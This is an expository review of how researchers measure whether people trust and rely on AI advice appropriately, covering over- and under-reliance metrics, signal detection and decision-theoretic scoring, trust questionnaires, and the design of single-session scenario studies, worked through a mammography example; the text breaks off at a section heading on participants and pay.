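# Measuring whether people trust AI advice the right amount: single-session scenarios and long-term studies in real use

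## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of study

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an AI system and how reliable that system is. The idea comes from research on industrial and transport automation, and researchers now apply it to AI advice in medicine, policing, investment and other fields. Most test it by giving people prepared cases to decide in a single session. Fewer follow the same users for weeks or study people in their real work.

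Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and would rate it 2 on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which 1 and 2 mean a benign finding and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. An AI system displays a suggested rating of 4 beside the image. *Trust* is an attitude, the radiologist's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is a behaviour, in this example changing the rating to 4. Whether that change is right depends on the *ground truth*, the correct answer to the case, which a biopsy might supply. If there is cancer, staying at 2 is *under-reliance*, because the radiologist has rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer. If there is no cancer, changing to 4 is *over-reliance*, because the radiologist has given up a correct answer to follow wrong advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following the advice in each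 case where it is right and rejecting it in each case where it is wrong.

If both answers had been 2, we couldn't tell whether the radiologist had relied on the AI, since the radiologist may never have looked at its suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes such cases for this reason. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that the two answers differ.

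*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers of brain scans. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers' results did not change. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including answers that the doctor might have got wrong alone.

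Human review is a common safeguard against AI error. In medicine, mandatory human oversight is one of the two safeguards most often proposed, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. But a reviewer who accepts all of the AI's advice corrects none of its errors, and one who rejects good advice as readily as bad can make the result worse. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies warn that automation bias can make people who read medical images less able to oversee the AI.

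### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The standard account of calibration is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which starts from two opposite kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

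Lee and See argue that trust affects both outcomes indirectly. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments with AI advice. They note that a user may report high trust in a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

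Lee and See describe calibration using a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. They add two other properties because trust can be at the right level overall and still be of little use.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of mammograms of fatty breast tissue and 75% of mammograms of dense tissue, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. If a radiologist expects the AI to be right 85% of the time on every image, their trust is correct on average but has no resolution, because they trust the AI too much on dense tissue and too little on fatty tissue.

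*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of a system or to particular moments. A user whose trust has high functional specificity trusts some functions more than others, such as the detection of small calcium deposits more than the detection of masses. If trust has high temporal specificity, it changes from moment to moment as the system's capability does, for example when the clinic installs a different scanner; otherwise it reflects only the system's long-run record.

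Averages of behaviour are misleading in the same way. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow its advice in 66.7% of cases. Every final decision is right if people reject only the wrong advice and correct it, but only 33.3% of decisions are right if they reject only good advice.

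Real users fall between these extremes, and their reliance is not always appropriate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants followed the advice 69.5% of the time. That is not excessive by one of the tests listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which counts reliance as excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. Yet they followed about 61% of the wrong advice, compared with 72% of the right advice. Some of this was surely agreement rather than reliance, but the study can't separate the two because participants saw the advice together with the listing and gave no answer of their own first. Still, only 64% of their final decisions were correct, while accepting every suggestion would have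 given 75%.

### When to follow the AI

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compares the AI's chance of being right on a single case with the user's own. The user should follow the AI if its chance is higher. A user who would be right half the time should therefore follow an AI with a 60% chance of being right, even though the familiar advice is to doubt an AI whenever it reports low confidence.

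Let *p* be the AI's chance of being right, *q* the user's, and *b* the chance that both are right. The AI alone is right with probability *p* − *b*, and the user alone with probability *q* − *b*. When the two disagree, they cannot both be right, so the AI's answer is more likely to be right whenever *p* is greater than *q*. The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. A radiologist may have good reason to call a patient back on the less likely of two readings, because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary second examination.

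Someone who applies this rule perfectly will still sometimes accept wrong advice. If the AI is right on 95% of images of a certain kind and the radiologist on 85%, the radiologist should follow the AI, and will then be wrong on one image in twenty. A study that compares decisions with the ground truth will count some of those cases as over-reliance, so a rate of over-reliance above zero does not by itself prove bad judgement.

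Overruling the AI out of general caution can also lower accuracy. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who accepts its advice in half the cases. In the other half, the user has to solve the problem in the time remaining and is right 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 55%, well below the aid's 70%. The calculation treats the user's rejections as unrelated to the aid's errors. A user who can spot those errors does better, which is why the ability to tell good advice from bad matters so much.

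In practice the user knows neither *p* nor *q*. Designers often display the AI's confidence as an estimate of *p*, but Ma and colleagues point out that people's self-confidence is a poor guide to *q*. They instead estimated *q* by modelling how each person made decisions and testing that model on similar past cases. In their experiment, 293 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Designs that used both estimates led to more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

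A new software version or a different mix of patients can also change *p*, and practice with the system can raise or lower *q*. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites work by Riedl and Bogert on chess players, who improved or stagnated depending on how they used the AI's feedback. Doctors may get worse after they start using AI. Sánchez discusses 19 endoscopists in Poland who found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered the three months before and the three months after, and it was not randomised, so the season or the mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, though, someone who was once right to overrule the AI could later be wrong to do so.

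Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to applying the calibration framework outside well-defined problems. Calibration presupposes that someone can say which advice was correct and that the user's goals stay the same while they decide. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail asks a tool for the way and takes the path it recommends, which is the shorter one. That path has no trees for shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The advice was correct and the reliance appropriate, but the recommendation was based only on distance, and the hiker also needed to stay safe. The objection seems right for choices like this. It has less force for mammograms, where a later test can usually establish whether there was a cancer, and for most calibration experiments, which use tasks with a checkable answer.

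### Two questions about a study's design

In a *scenario study*, people decide prepared cases, and nothing happens to anyone the cases describe. In a *live deployment*, they use the AI system in their actual work or life, with real consequences. A *longitudinal study* measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or longer. It is easy to run these together, as if every scenario study were short and every live study long. But whether the decisions are real is one question, and whether researchers follow the same users over time is another, so there are four kinds of study:

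- **Prepared cases in one session.** Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms beside the suggestions of a purported AI.
- **Prepared cases on more than one occasion.** Ten British breast-screening readers, in an experiment that Sánchez reviews, read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts, with a break between the two rounds.
- **Real decisions, without following the users.** The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women at random to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms, and compared the cancers found, not how the radiologists' reliance developed.
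- **Real decisions, with the same users followed over time.** Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, repeatedly measured the trust of 51 gig drivers, who take rides and deliveries through apps, as they used an AI tool to plan their working hours.

The boundary of the second kind, long-term studies in real use, is unclear. Some experiments track trust across a series of prepared legal cases, but a long series does not necessarily span a long period.

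Single-session scenario studies are by far the more common kind. Chen and colleagues note that most evaluations of trust in AI use hypothetical or low-stakes situations and measure trust only once. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers as participants, and 7 used a simulated AI. Lee and See write that a person's general disposition to trust matters most when the situation is ambiguous, and matters less as a relationship develops. A single measurement in a first session may therefore reflect a good deal of that disposition.

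Researchers judge such designs by three kinds of validity. *Internal validity* is how safely researchers can attribute a difference in results to what they changed. *External validity*, as the *Checklist for the qualitative evaluation of clinical studies* uses the term, is how far the effect holds for people and situations beyond the study. Sánchez rates the mammography experiment as strong on internal validity but does not think its figures carry over directly to practice. Prepared cases help internal validity because researchers choose the AI's errors and know every answer. In live work, researchers may learn the correct answer months later or never, unless they mix in *seeded cases*, whose answers they already know. Users also often lack *feedback*, which is information about the correct answer after they have made a decision. Live studies can still support conclusions about cause and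 effect if they assign participants at random, as MASAI did.

*Ecological validity* is how closely the conditions of a study resemble those to which its result is applied. The term is disputed. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) complain that psychologists use it to dismiss experiments without saying what they mean by it. Earlier writers proposed judging it by the stimuli, the task and the setting, and *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings*, a paper on acoustics, adds the participants. Holleman and colleagues doubt that studies can be graded from artificial to natural in this way, and ask researchers to name the specific situation they want to learn about. For the radiologist, that might be an experienced reader near the end of a long screening list, with an AI that is seldom wrong.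 A good simulation with radiologists would then be a better guide than a live study of gig drivers, even though the drivers' decisions were real.

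## How calibration is scored

In most experiments on AI advice, the user answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this sequence in at least part of the study. Psychologists used the same sequence to study human advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes their judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice.

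Suppose a radiologist has to say whether each of 200 mammograms shows cancer. Before seeing the AI's advice, the radiologist is right on 140, while the AI is right on 160. They agree on 140 images, and are right on 120 of those and wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 60, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time. The AI is right on 40 of these and the radiologist on 20. After seeing the advice, the radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 30 of the 40 images where the AI is right and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and doesn't change any answers where the two agreed.

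### Counting switches

The *switch rate* is the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer, here 42 out of 60, or 70%. The *agreement rate* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. It is higher, at 182 out of 200, or 91%, because it includes the 140 images on which the user and the AI agreed from the start.

Neither rate depends on who was right. Once researchers know the ground truth, they can split the disagreements in two, as Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, do:

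- Over-reliance rate = switches to wrong advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is wrong = 12/20 = 60%
- Under-reliance rate = refusals of right advice ÷ disagreements where the AI is right = 10/40 = 25%

Other studies report the same behaviour as two successes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice) = 30/40 = 75%
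- Relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice) = 8/20 = 40%

When a task has two possible answers, relative AI reliance is 100% minus the under-reliance rate, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the over-reliance rate. A paper that reports all four measures therefore reports only two separate results.

The radiologist's final answers are right on 158 of the 200 images, or 79%. These are the 120 images where the radiologist and the AI were both right initially, the 30 good switches and the 8 good refusals. Following the AI every time would have given 80%, and choosing the right side in every disagreement would have given 180 out of 200, or 90%.

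When answers are numbers, a user can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If the radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI says 60% and the radiologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means the user adopted it entirely. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction, which would give 1.33 here.) Like the switch rate, the weight of advice measures how far people moved, so a large move towards bad advice scores as high as one towards good advice.

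### Separating judgement from willingness

A user can have a low over-reliance rate because they spot bad advice or because they seldom accept any advice. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to disagreements, counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm.

The model supposes that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less credible. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and right advice seems more credible on average than wrong advice. The user accepts any advice that seems credible enough to pass some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). The position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the averages, is the *criterion*, *c*:

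*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0. The radiologist's hit rate of 0.75 converts to 0.67 and the false-alarm rate of 0.60 converts to 0.25, so *d′* is about 0.42 and *c* is about −0.46. A *d′* of 0 would mean that the radiologist accepted right and wrong advice equally often. The negative *c* means that the radiologist tends to accept advice, whether right or wrong.

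Real users often lean the other way, towards rejecting advice. Berger and colleagues analysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43, almost the same as the radiologist's, but a *c* of about +0.63. Someone who behaved like this in the mammogram example would get about 75% of answers right instead of 79%. This person and the radiologist are about equally poor at telling good advice from bad, so the difference is almost entirely due to caution.

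The best criterion depends on how often the AI is right in a disagreement and on what each kind of error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for people who check AI work for errors. Turned round to fit advice-taking, it tells the user to accept advice when the impression it makes is sufficiently more likely to come from right advice than from wrong. "Sufficiently" means by at least this ratio:

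(disagreements where the AI is wrong ÷ disagreements where it is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting right advice)

If both errors are equally harmful, the ratio for the radiologist is 20/40, or 0.5. With a *d′* of 0.42, the best criterion is about −1.65, which means the radiologist should accept 97% of the right advice and 92% of the wrong. Accuracy would then be 80.1%, hardly better than following the AI every time. If accepting wrong advice were twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, the ratio would be 1 and the best criterion 0. The paper defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. By that definition the radiologist, who accepts 60% of the wrong advice, is too strict when the errors are equally harmful and too lenient when accepting wrong advice is twice as harmful.

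Some studies use *d′* for a different quantity. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), it measures how well 131 people told two kinds of image apart, such as real photographs and AI-generated ones, first alone and then, in a later session, with AI advice. Right advice raised *d′* by about 1.4 to 1.5, and wrong advice lowered it by almost 0.7. If people had relied on the AI appropriately, wrong advice would have made almost no difference. The experimenters also told some participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to use the AI, but this didn't help. Overall, *d′* rose by 0.85 in that group and 0.89 in the other.

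### The best the user could have done

The radiologist's over-reliance rate is 60% and under-reliance rate is 25%, which suggests the radiologist should rely on the AI less. But the radiologist's final accuracy is 79%, below the AI's 80%, which suggests relying on it more. Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published experiments and built their decision-theoretic framework to resolve it.

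They compare the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has to choose between the user's own answer and the AI's. This person sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given what they see. The framework uses four scores:

- The *baseline* is the best score available without looking at individual cases, which means always following whichever of the two is better overall. For the radiologist, this is the AI's 80%.
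- The *benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's expected score. If the images contained enough clues to settle every disagreement, it would be 90%.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did. With 42 switches, the best placement is all 40 disagreements where the AI is right and 2 where it is wrong. This gives 120 + 40 + 18 = 178 right answers, or 89%.
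- The *behavioural score* is what the user achieved, 79%.

The gap of 11 percentage points between 90% and 79% has two parts. One point comes from following the AI the wrong number of times, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other ten come from following it on the wrong images, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the difference between baseline and benchmark, here 10 points, which gives 0.1 and 1.0. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI a little less would recover at most one point.

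This calculation overstates what the radiologist could have known. The real benchmark uses only information available to the user, and an image may contain no clue that the AI has misread it. Suppose 30 of the 60 disagreements concern fatty breast tissue, where the AI is right on 27, and the other 30 concern dense tissue, where it is right on only 13. If tissue type is the only useful clue, the best policy is to follow the AI on fatty tissue and overrule it on dense tissue, which gives 120 + 27 + 17 = 164 right answers, or 82%. With 42 switches, the best expected score is 81.2%. Against this benchmark, the radiologist loses 3 points instead of 11, with 0.8 due to the amount of reliance and 2.2 to poor discrimination.

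Whether the radiologist's 70% switch rate is too high also depends on the information in the images. Under the tissue policy, the appropriate rate is 50%, so the radiologist over-relies on the AI. If nothing in the images indicated which disagreements the AI had got right, the appropriate rate would be 100%, because the AI is right in two out of three disagreements. A 70% rate would then be under-reliance.

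Researchers seldom know exactly how informative their cases are. When every case is unique, as with images or text, Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmark from above and below. For the upper estimate, they treat the recorded outcomes as if the user could have foreseen them, as the 90% in the example does. This can exaggerate discrimination loss, since some errors counted as avoidable may have been unforeseeable. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group. They used the upper estimate for their main results but report that the lower estimate led to the same conclusions.

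They then reanalysed three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions, with and without explanations, and suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, according to Berger and colleagues. Even a rational decision-maker gained very little by consulting the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

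The framework applies only when the user must pick one of two answers. It doesn't cover a radiologist who changes a probability estimate from 20% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. Guo and colleagues leave extending it to such cases for later work.

### Do trust questionnaires predict reliance?

A questionnaire is much easier to administer than any of these measures. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, describes the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item version. Scores on both changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But people who intend to rely on a system may not do so, and trust scores often predict behavior poorly.

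Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested this with 300 online participants, of whom 298 finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each read the records of 15 students and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on 4 of the 15. They received no feedback after individual cases and filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

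Trust scores correlated with the agreement rate at *r* = .25 and, among participants who had given an initial answer, with the switch rate at .25 as well. Differences in reported trust therefore account for about 6% of the differences in either behaviour (.25 squared). The two behavioural measures correlated with each other at .70. The weak correlation between trust and the switch rate may be partly due to noise. The averages suggest that each person disagreed with the AI on only about six students, and a switch rate based on so few decisions is imprecise, which lowers its correlation with any other measure.

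Other studies also find a modest link between trust and reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at .425 with following the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier work on automation and concluded that the correlation across people was quite low on average.

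Srinivasan and Thomason seem to contradict all this, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switch rates. Their participants, who included 20 doctors making diagnoses, rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems, once they had learned the correct answer. The researchers compared each rating with what the person did at the next disagreement with the AI. But they pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust before calculating the correlations. Pooling removes most of the differences between individual decisions, so the averages can correlate at 0.9 even if the correlation between people is weak. The effect is still sizeable, as doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. A rating taken just before a decision, by someone who has seen how the AI performs, may well be more informative than a questionnaire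 at the end of a session without feedback.

Most of these measures require participants to answer before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues also tested the effect of this step by randomly assigning about half of their participants to answer first and showing the others the advice immediately. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that answering first reduced over-reliance, but in this study it made the odds of accepting wrong advice about 1.6 times as high. (This figure includes cases where the participant's own first answer was already wrong.) Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's advice afterwards.

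Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, and not always in the same direction. In one experiment, veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often when they had to answer first. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, they found that answering first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. A switch rate from a study that asks for an initial answer may therefore not apply to a product that displays its advice at once.

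### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis found three competing views of appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. Ten experiments took the *traditional view* and compared only the advice and the final answer. Another ten took the *appropriateness view*, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and considered only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The other two took the *dominance view* of Cabitza and colleagues and measured whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. The table applies their labels to the radiologist's 200 decisions.

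| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Images | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 20 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 10 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
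| wrong | right | right | 30 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 12 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | 120 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

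The over-reliance rate depends heavily on the choice of view. The traditional view counts every wrong answer that the radiologist shares with the AI, so over-reliance is 32 out of 40, or 80%. The appropriateness view gives the 60% calculated earlier. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's own appendix divides the 12 bad switches by all 60 disagreements, which gives 20%. Over-reliance rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

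The appropriateness view is better for judging the AI's influence on the user because it leaves out mere agreement. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives the inclusion of such agreement as the drawback of the traditional measure. But the traditional measure shows how many of the AI's errors get through, which matters to a hospital that relies on human review. Here 32 of 40 get through, and the appropriateness view leaves out 20 of them because the radiologist made the same mistake independently. The dominance view also separates these cases, though it confusingly labels a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance".

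When there are only two possible answers, appropriate reliance in the traditional view is the same as being right, as the 158 images in the table show. A higher score therefore need not reflect better judgement. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will tend to raise the score. In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people were no better at overruling wrong advice. They did so 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

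In all three views, a decision's grade also depends on how it turned out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) criticises the usual definition, and Guo and colleagues credit it with the idea of grading the user's strategy instead, based on whether following the AI was the better choice given how likely the user and the AI each were to be right. Their benchmark turns that idea into a calculation.

### The data each measure needs

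| Measure | Initial answer | Ground truth | Enough wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | no | no | no |
| Agreement rate | no | no | no |
| Switch rate, weight of advice | yes | no | no |
| Final accuracy | no | yes | no |
| Under-reliance, relative AI reliance | yes | yes | no |
| Over-reliance, relative self-reliance | yes | yes | yes |
| *d′* and criterion | yes | yes | yes |
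| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | yes | yes | yes |

In a scenario study, researchers can get the *initial answer* by asking for it just before they show the advice. They can also ask in a separate session, to keep the question from influencing the final answer. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips alone and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed the same clips with AI advice. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches may have had nothing to do with the AI.

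A control group that receives no advice can also be used to estimate what people would have decided alone. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 25% of the people who saw its advice do. The advice reduced disagreement by 15 of a possible 40 percentage points, which Berger and colleagues treat as an acceptance rate of 37.5%. This method gives an average but can't identify which individuals switched. Live systems usually record the AI's output and the final decision, but not what the user would have decided alone.

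*Ground truth* is available for prepared cases, but in live work it is often late or missing. Some tasks have no single correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all of these measures came from classification tasks, and that text from generative AI often can't be marked simply right or wrong.

It is hard to include *enough wrong advice* to score one person precisely. The radiologist's over-reliance rate of 60% comes from only 20 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The interval for *d′* is roughly −0.3 to 1.1, so even after 200 decisions we couldn't be sure that this radiologist can tell good advice from bad at all. Spillner and colleagues had only four AI errors per person, which is plenty for a group average across 298 people but too few to measure any one person's reliance well. With so few errors, individual rates of 0% or 100% are common, and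 *z* is infinite at both. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes, is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so that 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5. *Interacting with fallible AI* adds a Bayesian model that estimates how uncertain each person's *d′* is.

The shortage gets worse as AI improves. In the example, the AI is wrong on one image in five, and the radiologist independently makes half of the same mistakes. If the AI were wrong on one image in a hundred and the radiologist still made half of the same mistakes, researchers would need about 4,000 images to get 20 disagreements in which the AI was wrong. A radiologist might read that many in ordinary work, but researchers might need seeded cases to know which advice was wrong. In a single session, researchers can get enough errors only by making the AI wrong more often than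 it would be in use.

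## How a single-session scenario study works and what it has found

In a single-session study, researchers usually plan the cases and the AI's errors in advance. Every participant then gets similar material in one sitting, which often lasts 10 to 35 minutes in online experiments. Most of the choices that make the results easier to interpret also make the session less like real work.

### Imagining a decision and making one

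In some scenario studies, participants don't make any decisions. For *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine being patients in four eye consultations. Depending on the group, the doctor worked without AI, used an AI that highlighted features of the retinal image, or used one that also suggested a diagnosis. Participants then rated their trust in the doctor's decision from 1 to 7.

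Average trust was 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In a follow-up with 570 people, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance when the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's output.

These ratings show how people feel about a doctor who uses AI, but not whether their trust is calibrated. The stories left out what the AI had concluded and whether the doctor agreed, so there was no right or wrong advice to accept. Participants also rated how willing they were to follow the doctor's advice, but every story ended with a worrying result, which may have made them willing regardless of how the doctor reached it. Still, the method avoids experimenting on the care of real patients, which is a clear advantage for this question.

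To measure calibration, researchers need people to make decisions that have a right answer, and the type of decision matters. Some evaluations of AI explanations use a *proxy task*, such as predicting what the AI will answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman compared such a task with one in which people used the AI's advice to make their own decisions. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they decided. An explanation may help someone anticipate the AI's answer without helping them notice when it is wrong.

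### Choosing the cases and planting the errors

Researchers start with cases for which they already know the correct answer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took old screening mammograms from a Stockholm hospital and used two years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. Half of the examinations they selected came from women with cancer. In the MASAI trial, standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. At that rate, researchers would need about 20,000 examinations to get 100 cancers. Including a higher share of cancers lets them use far fewer examinations, but readers are then sorting two equally common kinds of image rather than looking for a rare disease.

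Other researchers make up their cases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits a maze led to. They generated the mazes by computer, tested them on six crowd workers, and kept only the small mazes that all six solved and the larger ones that at least one got wrong. They could then vary the difficulty without changing the task. The drawback is that few people will ever ask an AI for help with a maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede this, but compare the task to chess, where players do use AI.

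The researchers then need a real or simulated AI. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a commercial system, so its errors were real. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, simulated one so that they could control how often it erred and how. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that had few carbohydrates. Participants who looked carefully at the photograph had a fair chance of catching this error, which may not be true of a real system's errors on a difficult scan.

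A study can also use real advice and still choose which errors participants see. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) ran a real classifier on pictures of skin lesions before the experiment began. They assembled sets of 15 pictures, with at least one missed melanoma and one false alarm in each set. They also chose some displays with conflicting signals, such as a very high melanoma score beside a very low reliability score. The classifier had actually made these errors, but a user would not normally see them in that mixture.

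The simulated AI was wrong on 3 of every 12 meals in the food experiment and on 6 of 30 mazes in the main maze experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose 80% accuracy for the maze experiment because people working alone had solved 83.5% of the mazes in a pilot, so participants had no general reason to follow the AI or to ignore it. Many real systems are wrong much less often, and people may respond differently to rare errors.

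The number of possible answers also affects the score. If a question has two answers, someone who guesses at random will match the AI's wrong answer half of the time and seem to have relied on it. With four answers this happens a quarter of the time, and with ten, a tenth. Guessing therefore distorts the measure of over-reliance less in tasks with many possible answers, though many decisions at work, such as whether to call a patient back, have only two.

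Finally, the researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Buçinca and colleagues showed each participant two randomly chosen versions of the AI display and varied the order of the meals. Any difference in behavior between displays is then due to either the displays or luck, and a large sample makes luck unlikely. When the order is fixed, other explanations remain. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists read the examinations first without AI, then with AI at least six weeks later. The break made it harder for them to remember the images, but by the second round they also had more practice with a set containing many cancers.

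### Participants and pay

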